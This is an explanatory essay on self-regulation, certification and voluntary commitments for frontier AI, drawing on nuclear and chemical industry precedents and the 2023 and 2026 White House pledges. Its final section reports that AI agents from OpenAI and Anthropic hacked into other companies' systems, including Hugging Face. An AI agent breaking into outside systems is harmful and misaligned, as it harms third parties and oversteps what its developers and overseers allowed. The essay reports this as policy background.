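# Self-regulation, standards and certification for frontier AI, 2026 to 2036

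## How an industry governs itself, and why it would

Frontier AI governance is the body of rules under which a small number of companies build, test and release frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Lawmakers and companies usually identify these models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, or by scores on standard tests. The companies that train them are called frontier developers, and the best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

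The rules aim to prevent a few kinds of harm. A model might help an attacker break into computers, or help someone with little training in biology make a biological weapon. Developers might lose control of a system that pursues goals nobody gave it and resists correction. Models that do AI research might improve their successors faster than anyone can test those successors. In each case, much of the damage would fall on people who didn't build or buy the model, which is the usual economic argument for government regulation. Developers nonetheless wrote, or helped write, most of the rules that now govern them.

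### From a promise to a statute

In self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and enforces them on its members. In co-regulation, the law sets the duty and industry helps write the detailed rules for meeting it. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) places co-regulation on a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation.

Rules for frontier AI can be placed on a line from voluntary commitments to statute. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make. A safety framework, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, starts out as one, and the company can rewrite it alone. A code that several firms sign is harder to change. A self-regulatory organisation is further along the line. It is a private body, funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for its members,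 often under a public agency. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be one, while the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is a form of co-regulation. Under statute, the state both writes the rules and punishes breaches.

Governments can be involved in self-regulation to different degrees, which the OECD describes using a scale from the researchers Bartle and Vass. At the lowest level, the state gives a scheme only tacit support. At higher levels, it backs the scheme openly, gives the industry body legal powers, or hands over some of a public authority's duties. Some financial regulators make membership of a scheme a condition of the licence to trade, so a firm that breaks the industry's rules can lose its business. People also use the term "self-regulation" for a pledge on a company's website.

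An industry's own standard can also become government regulation. The American toy industry's trade association wrote a safety standard in 1976, and according to the OECD, the US consumer safety regulator turned it into a binding rule in 2012.

### One certificate, from standard to withdrawal

Private rules need someone to check them, usually a chain of organisations in which each vouches for the next. One example is the chain behind a certificate that Anthropic holds.

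The chain starts with a technical standard, an agreed written specification of how to make, test or manage something. In this case it is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not issue certificates. Outside firms provide certification, a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard.

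Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that another body has formally recognised them as competent to certify. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. The first it accredited was Schellman, a compliance firm, and in January 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman had certified it. ANAB's requirements now include ISO/IEC 42006, a standard written in 2025 for bodies that audit AI management systems. ISO points out that accreditation is not compulsory, so a buyer who sees a certificate still has to check whether the certifier is accredited, and by whom.

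A developer must be audited before it can be certified. In an audit, someone outside the team responsible examines the developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's national accreditor, lists the international rules for audits clause by clause. A certifier may not run its client's internal audits or sell the client advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Auditors record each failure to meet the standard. The certifier must verify that any major failure has been fixed before it grants the certificate, but a plan is enough for a minor one. The people who decide on the certificate must not be the ones who carried out the audit.

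A certification cycle normally lasts three years, and European Accreditation (2026) has told certifiers that they may not avoid this by issuing one-year certificates. Certifiers carry out follow-up audits at least once a calendar year, except in renewal years, with the first within twelve months, according to training material from the accreditor IAS (2021). If a client persistently or seriously fails the requirements, or refuses to admit the auditors, the certifier must suspend the certificate. Suspension seldom exceeds six months. If the client still has not solved the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, from DNV, another large certifier, lists triggers that include unpaid fees and a serious accident that exposes an ineffective management system. The customer normally has 21 days to appeal.

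These controls are real, but they cover how a company manages its AI work. The certificate does not establish whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon. The auditors check only samples, a limit they must state in their report, and the company they audit pays them.

### Why rivals would bind themselves

Competing firms do not usually take on extra costs voluntarily. According to the OECD, the threat of government regulation has often led them to do so, since a law can be more costly and less flexible than rules they write themselves. In 2010, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large phone bill. The American mobile operators' association revised its own code, and the OECD reports that the commission put its rule on hold while reserving the right to act if firms did not comply.

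Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) modelled this bargain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a stricter law. Firms cut just enough that lobbying would not be worth the cost to consumers. They need not cut anything if organising is very expensive. If it is very cheap, no cut that firms can afford will stop consumers from lobbying, and firms may stop making voluntary cuts.

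The evidence partly fits. US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, unregulated at the time, fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where conservation groups had more members per head, which Maxwell and colleagues use as their measure of the threat of regulation. The measure is loose, because customers and employees in those states may also be more demanding. Under the model's conditions, both sides do better with voluntary cuts than they would after a lobbying fight, but the cuts can leave pollution control further from the social optimum than the law would have.

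Protecting a shared reputation is another motive for self-regulation. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies everywhere came under suspicion. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how other firms' share prices moved in the five days after each of 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms with plants in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. After Bhopal the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and it became negligible once the industry had set up Responsible Care, a joint code of conduct. Other changes over those twenty years may have contributed, but Barnett and King tested whether investors were forgetting Bhopal and found no significant sign of it.

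Earlier studies of the code, which Barnett and King review, found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Investors still became less worried, probably because the industry had become better at explaining itself before and after accidents. A shared reputation therefore gives firms a strong reason to make the whole industry look safe, but whether they also become safer depends on whether anyone can tell safer firms from those that only look safe.

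A bank or hospital that buys access to an AI model has little way to judge how well the developer tested it for dangerous capabilities. A careful developer would therefore like a credential that a careless one could not get. Barnett and King list four conditions for this: poor performers must lose more from membership than they gain, good performers must want to join, a credible party (usually an outside auditor) must check, and customers or others must be able to reward and punish firms individually. They found no sign that Responsible Care protected its members by setting them apart from other firms. They do cite evidence that certification to ISO's management standards distinguishes firms in this way. Buyers care about that certificate, and outsiders award it.

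AI developers may have one more motive, the fear of a race. Each may believe that longer testing would be wise but that a rival would release its model in the meantime. A binding agreement would let them all slow down without any falling behind.

### Why such agreements unravel

However, a firm can enjoy most of these benefits without contributing to them, which economists call free riding. Jennifer Nash, writing on trade association codes, observes that firms outside an association still gain from its collective work, such as lobbying. The relief that followed Responsible Care reached members and non-members alike.

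King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe two ways in which members can undermine a code. Poor performers join to hide among the good ones (adverse selection), and members adopt the rules on paper while skimping on the work (moral hazard). A code can even make matters worse by making all firms look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Without a code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences.

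Some scholars have more faith in informal influences, such as embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and the exchange of good practice. King and Lenox compared that view with the pessimistic one in their study of Responsible Care and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. A weak scheme can still last for years while changing very little. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of chemical industry data and found that firms seemed to take part to sustain a generally useful institution, rather than to gain benefits reserved for members.

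The OECD adds that sponsors may have to weaken rules to win support, and that a self-regulatory body can grow too close to its members. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which the firms that a rule-making body should govern control it instead. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012. A government survey the next year found that lenders did not fully comply with them, and that the industry had failed to regulate itself effectively. The OECD's 23 detailed case studies are more positive, but the OECD deliberately left out areas where self-regulation did not work.

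A small game shows why good intentions are not enough. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model fully or skip testing and release it early. The payoffs are invented and represent the total value of each outcome to each developer, with A's listed first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A skips** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B tests, A gets 10 by testing and 12 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 4 by testing and 6 by skipping. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 6 each, although each would get 10 if both tested. A promise to test doesn't change these numbers, so each still does better by skipping.

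Suppose every developer that skips testing loses an amount *p*, whether through a fine, a lost contract or a withdrawn certificate. If its rival tests, a developer earns 12 − *p* by skipping and 10 by testing. If its rival skips, it earns 6 − *p* by skipping and 4 by testing. Testing is better in both cases when *p* exceeds 2. With a penalty of 3, for instance, skipping earns 9 instead of 10 or 3 instead of 4, so both developers test, and each earns 10 without paying the penalty. Self-interested rivals might therefore ask for a rule that penalizes skipping.

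The result depends on inspectors catching every breach. If they catch only one skipped test in four, a developer that cares about average returns will weigh only a quarter of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 8. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 20. Spending more on detection can therefore make up for a smaller penalty, and vice versa, but a scheme with poor inspection and mild penalties fails.

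Repetition can help. Suppose the developers face the same choice with every new model, and each threatens to skip forever once the other has skipped. Cheating then brings 12 now and 6 in every later round, while honesty brings 10 in every round. If a developer values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, honesty is at least as good as cheating when 10/(1 − *d*) is at least 12 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*), that is, when *d* is at least one third. This condition is not demanding if each side can see what the other did and neither expects a single release to decide the race.

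An outsider is a bigger problem for the scheme. If B stays out and skips testing, the penalty still makes testing A's best choice, but A now earns 4, less than the 6 it earned without the scheme. A will want to leave, or will refuse to join until B does.

The table includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If the payoff for mutual skipping were 11 instead of 6, both developers would skip testing and have no reason to write a rule against it, even if each untested model put the public at great risk. Self-regulation can fix the harm that firms do to one another, but it addresses harm to third parties only where law, liability, customers or public anger gives the firms a reason to prevent it.

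### Four questions for every case

The arrangements differ too much for a single score, so we ask the same four questions about each. Who writes the rules? Who checks that firms follow them? What is the penalty for a breach, and has anyone ever applied it? Who is left out, such as developers that never signed or the public that bears the risk?

ISO's process produced the standard behind Anthropic's certificate. Schellman audits Anthropic against that standard, and ANAB oversees Schellman. The sanction is losing the certificate, which hurts only as much as customers care about it. A developer that never applies faces no sanction, and the written audit report goes to the audited company, not to the people a badly managed model might harm.

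## Two older industries that policed themselves: nuclear power and chemicals

The American nuclear power industry set up a scheme to police itself in 1979, and the chemical industry did the same in 1989, each after a disaster. Nuclear operators let engineers from other companies into their control rooms and accepted a score based on what those engineers found. Chemical companies mostly graded themselves until 2005.

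### Inspectors in the control room

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) months after a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously. It has 22 members, and their dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. Utility chief executives sit on its board. INPO writes its standards with the industry's help and sets them above what the law requires.

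INPO teams visit each plant about every two years. A full review has usually taken 18 to 25 specialists, some on loan from other utilities. They spend two weeks on site, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, follow maintenance work and question managers. The plant then gets a score from 1 (best) to 5, and the team delivers its findings to the utility's chief executive in person.

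The public never sees these scores. Members may not pass INPO's reports outside the company, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits, because it believes plant staff will speak frankly only in private. Chief executives, however, see the plants ranked in a closed session at INPO's yearly conference, according to Reliabilityweb. Attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is compulsory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew how his company's two reactors were doing but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

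A bad score also costs money, because the utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives INPO's evaluation reports and the results affect what members pay. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

INPO has few formal punishments. Its chief executive can take a complaint to the member's chief executive, then to the member's board, and as a last step INPO can suspend the membership. Unlike FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator, INPO cannot put a firm out of business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has that power. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator has not reported it, INPO promises to make sure the NRC finds out.

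### Asleep at Peach Bottom

In the 1980s the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania, resisted this pressure for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a history of the station's troubles for the company's board in January 1988, and the company forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline and told the company's two top executives. The inspectors returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", sent a special letter when managers reacted defensively, and met the two executives privately in April 1986. The NRC was also pressing the company. That October, the plant's score improved from 5 to 4.

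On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had reportedly been sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its crews more professional. They had tried telling management first. In later company interviews, one or more witnesses described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and other times when operators played video games or had rubber-band fights.

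INPO had complained for years about weak supervision, but Pate acknowledged that conditions were worse than the company had told INPO. Even after the shutdown, an executive at first refused to show INPO the interview records. INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 in September 1987. Pate then wrote to the board that nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable, and asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

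The NRC's shutdown order had much more influence. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) records that the agency had lost "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be run safely. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in NRC history at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

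King and Lenox write that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has twice shown the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case a shutdown followed. Pate's chronology of Peach Bottom lists no such disclosure before that plant's shutdown. INPO identified the management problem at Peach Bottom early but could not get it fixed, and it took whistleblowers and a public agency to stop the plant.

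### How much credit INPO deserves

The best-known account of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is more favourable. It draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe a transformation of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, and calls INPO's method "communitarian regulation". The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the owners of the best. As King and Lenox summarise the argument, INPO also had unusual advantages: there were few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

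Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, has also praised INPO. He told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that its process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

The rate of emergency reactor shutdowns, or scrams, is one measure of how well a nuclear plant runs. INPO reports that scram rates were at record lows for two consecutive years before rising in late 2023 and early 2024. It traced the equipment faults behind the rise to four systems, including main transformers and turbine generators. Scrams caused by generator problems had also increased between 1999 and 2003, from about two a year to about five across the industry. INPO began sending specialist teams to plants in 2004 and suspended the visits once performance had improved. The typical American plant can now deliver more than 93 per cent of its maximum output over time.

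Both critics and admirers of INPO have trouble separating its effect from other causes. The NRC was regulating the same plants, and operators were gaining experience. Operators also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million, by an INPO executive's estimate. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold reactors to companies that specialised in running them. An owner that sells power on the open market loses revenue whenever a reactor stops, so it has a strong reason to prevent breakdowns whether or not INPO visits.

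The plant sales cannot explain the earlier gains. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published before most of the sales, that modelled INPO's effects and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to it. A model is weaker evidence than a comparison with plants outside the scheme, but there were no such plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, two economists who study the chemical industry, say this problem is common when nearly all the firms in an industry join at once. INPO probably helped, given how closely it inspects plants and how much a bad score can cost, but nobody can say by how much.

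### Chemical companies grade themselves

Unlike nuclear power, the chemical industry allows a comparison between companies that joined its code, Responsible Care, and those that didn't, because most never joined. The industry's main trade association made the code a condition of membership in 1989, five years after the Bhopal gas leak. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent.

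The code consisted of ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. These required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. A member had to reduce waste continually, for example, but chose its own target, and King and Lenox note that using less office paper could have satisfied the requirement. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

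King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the toxic emissions that the plants reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. A plant counted as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care.

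Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about 0.05 standard deviations a year, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That second test had little data to draw on because few firms joined or left the programme during the period. In absolute terms, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the public's attention to firms outside it.

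Firms choose whether to join, which makes such comparisons difficult. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join in search of help, the code will look less effective than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this problem with instrumental variables, which here are influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For instance, pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might lead the whole company to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits. The study uses data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

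Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. This is a large effect, given that pollution across all the plants was falling by only 4 per cent a year. The exact figure deserves some caution, because in an earlier draft with a smaller sample, the economists found no reduction from membership, and only some of their tests showed an increase in air pollution relative to plant size, of 7 to 9 per cent. None of these results supports the idea that the code made members cleaner.

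The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same years. This time they used pollution rules as the outside influence, since pressure from those rules made firms more likely to join but should not have affected accidents. By this method, membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. The first estimate is more than four times the second, but even the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

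The same code reduced accidents but not pollution, probably because accidents harm the companies themselves, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. An explosion injures a company's own workers, stops its production and, as Barnett and King found, can hurt its rivals' share prices. Members therefore had their own reasons to take the safety rules seriously, but the association gave them little reason to do the same with the pollution rules.

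### Outside certifiers arrive

From 1996, before it turned to outsiders, the association had people from other chemical companies review each member's procedures, but these reviews were not audits. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test by the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign organisation. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

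In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round, and they must renew their certification every three years. Academic criticism may have contributed to the change. According to the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

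Studies of the independent certification requirement have had disappointing results. Certification had looked like what the program lacked, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had warned specifically against relying on schemes without it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing how emissions changed at members' plants and at others after the requirement took effect, and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant change.

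A statistically insignificant result does not prove that there was no effect, and by 2005 there may have been less to gain. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that membership no longer significantly reduced accidents after 1995, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up. But the certificate also shared a weakness with Anthropic's, because it covered management practices and a company could therefore pass and keep polluting.

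### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The two histories suggest a list of conditions for effective self-regulation, with certification only one part of it.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts all | Strongly: a single accident could end public support for reactors | Yes for major accidents, hardly for routine emissions |
| Every important firm belongs | All licensed operators | About 160 firms in 1996, with most of the industry's output |
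| Competition is limited | Yes, especially before the 1990s | No |
| Experts inspect performance | Engineers score each plant | Self-assessment, then audits of management practices |
| Breaches bring a real sanction | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance | Expulsion, unused when King and Lenox wrote |
| A regulator stands in reserve | The NRC can close a plant | No regulator enforced the code |

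Frontier developers share some of the nuclear industry's exposure to one another's failures. If one company's model helped someone kill thousands of people, voters would probably demand rules for every developer. However, rivals may profit from a failure that is embarrassing but not catastrophic, because a business unhappy with one AI model can switch to another developer's. A utility that shuts a reactor does not usually lose its customers to the utility in the next state. Some harms would also be hard to trace to any particular model, which weakens developers' fear of being blamed for them.

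The small number of firms is more encouraging. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, fewer than INPO has members, so their chief executives could easily meet. The difficulty is getting new companies to join. INPO now faces this problem with reactor start-ups, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit. New companies have not seen how membership improves reliability and, as one industry consultant told Camacho, tend to question any cost that does not directly help them make money. Young AI companies would have the same doubts about joining a similar body.

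Expert inspection is possible for AI but awkward, because many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for its developer or for a competitor. INPO faces a similar problem. It borrows engineers for its inspections and forbids members to use what they learn for competitive advantage. That rule is easier to follow when plants do not compete for the same customers. At an AI company, a borrowed engineer might see the unreleased product that a rival most wants to copy. Inspections would also have to be more frequent, because a developer can release several generations of models in the two years between INPO visits. And nobody yet knows as much about what makes a powerful AI model safe as nuclear inspectors know about how to run a control room well.

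Sanctions for AI companies are weaker still. Nuclear operators need insurance and a federal licence, and both give INPO's judgement some force. The United States has no agency that licenses frontier models in the way the NRC licenses reactors. A private inspector that found an AI company's executives as stubborn as those at Peach Bottom could embarrass them or expel the company from membership, but there might be no authority it could ask to stop the work.

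Even a strong regulator may not remain available to back up self-regulation. At the White House's direction, the NRC is cutting its oversight resources, and Nieh has defended plans for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning has some merit while INPO works well, but INPO has always operated alongside the NRC. If a government relaxed its supervision of AI because the developers' own scheme seemed to be succeeding, it could remove one of the reasons the scheme was succeeding.

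An American scheme could bind every American company and still lose its members' support if they believed that Chinese rivals were skipping the same tests. American and Chinese nuclear operators do cooperate. INPO runs the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges international peer reviews. The centre's members include Chinese state companies, and it has helped Chinese plants move from construction to operation. But cooperation is easier for nuclear operators than for AI developers, because an American utility loses no sales when a Chinese reactor runs well. Even so, INPO reports that increasingly complex US export controls have reduced what it can share.

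## Promises made to governments, from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

No American agency can shut down a frontier developer the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. Since 2023 the White House, under Presidents Biden and Trump, has instead asked developers for public promises. The newest promises are easier to check than the first, but none carries a penalty for breaking it.

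### Eight commitments in 2023

On 21 July 2023 Biden hosted seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments. The companies would test models before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers. They would protect unreleased model weights and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways to label AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

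The commitment to protect model weights was among the more concrete. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies would give access only to employees who needed it for their jobs. They would also set up a "robust insider threat detection program" and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", but nobody defined "robust" or "appropriately secure".

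The scope was narrow too. In the July version, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they excluded GPT-4 and the companies' other existing products. That threshold would have been largely irrelevant to most of the companies that joined in September. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered any model more powerful than the best one the company had made. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Nobody revoked the commitments, even after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

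### Sixteen companies scored

The White House did not arrange for anyone to monitor the companies or report their progress to the public. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do both in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For instance, the promise to research societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

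The researchers then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. To earn the point for its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection did. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on about a quarter of them, largely because the commitments were vaguely worded, and the whole group then settled the final scores.

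The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies signed first, much as Responsible Care's membership partly reflected which firms had dirtier plants.

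Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, while at least ten companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none. The average was either 17 or 23 per cent, depending on whether Palantir, a data analysis company, earned no points or all three, which the study reports inconsistently. Some of the zeros mean little because several signatories largely do not develop models. The best result, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated content, is also less impressive than it looks, because half the companies made no audio or image models and received most of their points automatically.

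The scores are based on public evidence, so a zero means that the researchers did not find enough of it, which does not show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had disclosed something, so complete silence is hard to justify.

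A point shows that a company published a suitable document, but the practice it describes may not work. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The study shows that almost a year and a half after the first signing, an outsider who looked hard could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of future pledges publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they did about each commitment.

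### Letting the government test first

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let staff at the US AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, work directly with their models and assess the risks. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In voluntary pre-release testing, a developer gives government specialists access to a model before releasing it to the public. The specialists look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and report what they find to the developer, which decides what to do. This is the nearest equivalent in American AI policy to INPO's plant visits, because the testers examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's description of it. But CAISI cannot delay a release, and no federal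 law requires developers to allow the testing.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 dealt with developers voluntarily giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". The administration had completed a framework by August but had not published it, so outsiders could not hold developers to its terms.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a difficult year at the US government centre that tests AI models. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre is supposed to test, has urged policymakers to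 give the centre more money and support.

The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that political staff might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could happen, and as long as the evaluations are unpublished, the public cannot tell whether anyone has softened them.

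### The four clauses of the 2026 accord

The next pledge came after OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that incident did the most to prompt the pledge.

On 29 September 2026, after lunch with technology executives at the White House, Trump published the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. He also called it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses that name. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the executives who signed: Sundar Pichai for Google's parent company Alphabet, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for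 OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. Trump also signed the commitment.

Zuckerberg suggested the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it, according to reports collected in Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", so no signatory has to check a rival.

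**Internal controls.** Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. This goes further than the 2023 promise to test models before release, which matters because an agent can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. But the clause sets no level of capability at which a company must stop. Each company also promises to stop its models from hacking into technical systems or using them "in unintended ways". This may be the easiest promise in the accord to check, because a company hacked by an AI agent has good reason to report it.

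**Internal review.** Each company will empower a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work. The New York Times found that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Executives had asked for faster testing, and it went ahead without adequate security checks. To help in that case, a review team would have needed the power to delay a test. The 2023 pledge also included empowering safety teams, which Wang and colleagues could confirm at only two of sixteen companies.

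Under the 2026 accord, the companies will work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The 2023 signatories promised to use outside experts in testing but did not promise to let auditors judge the results. If auditors check a model only against its designers' intentions, it could pass while doing something dangerous that the designers were willing to allow.

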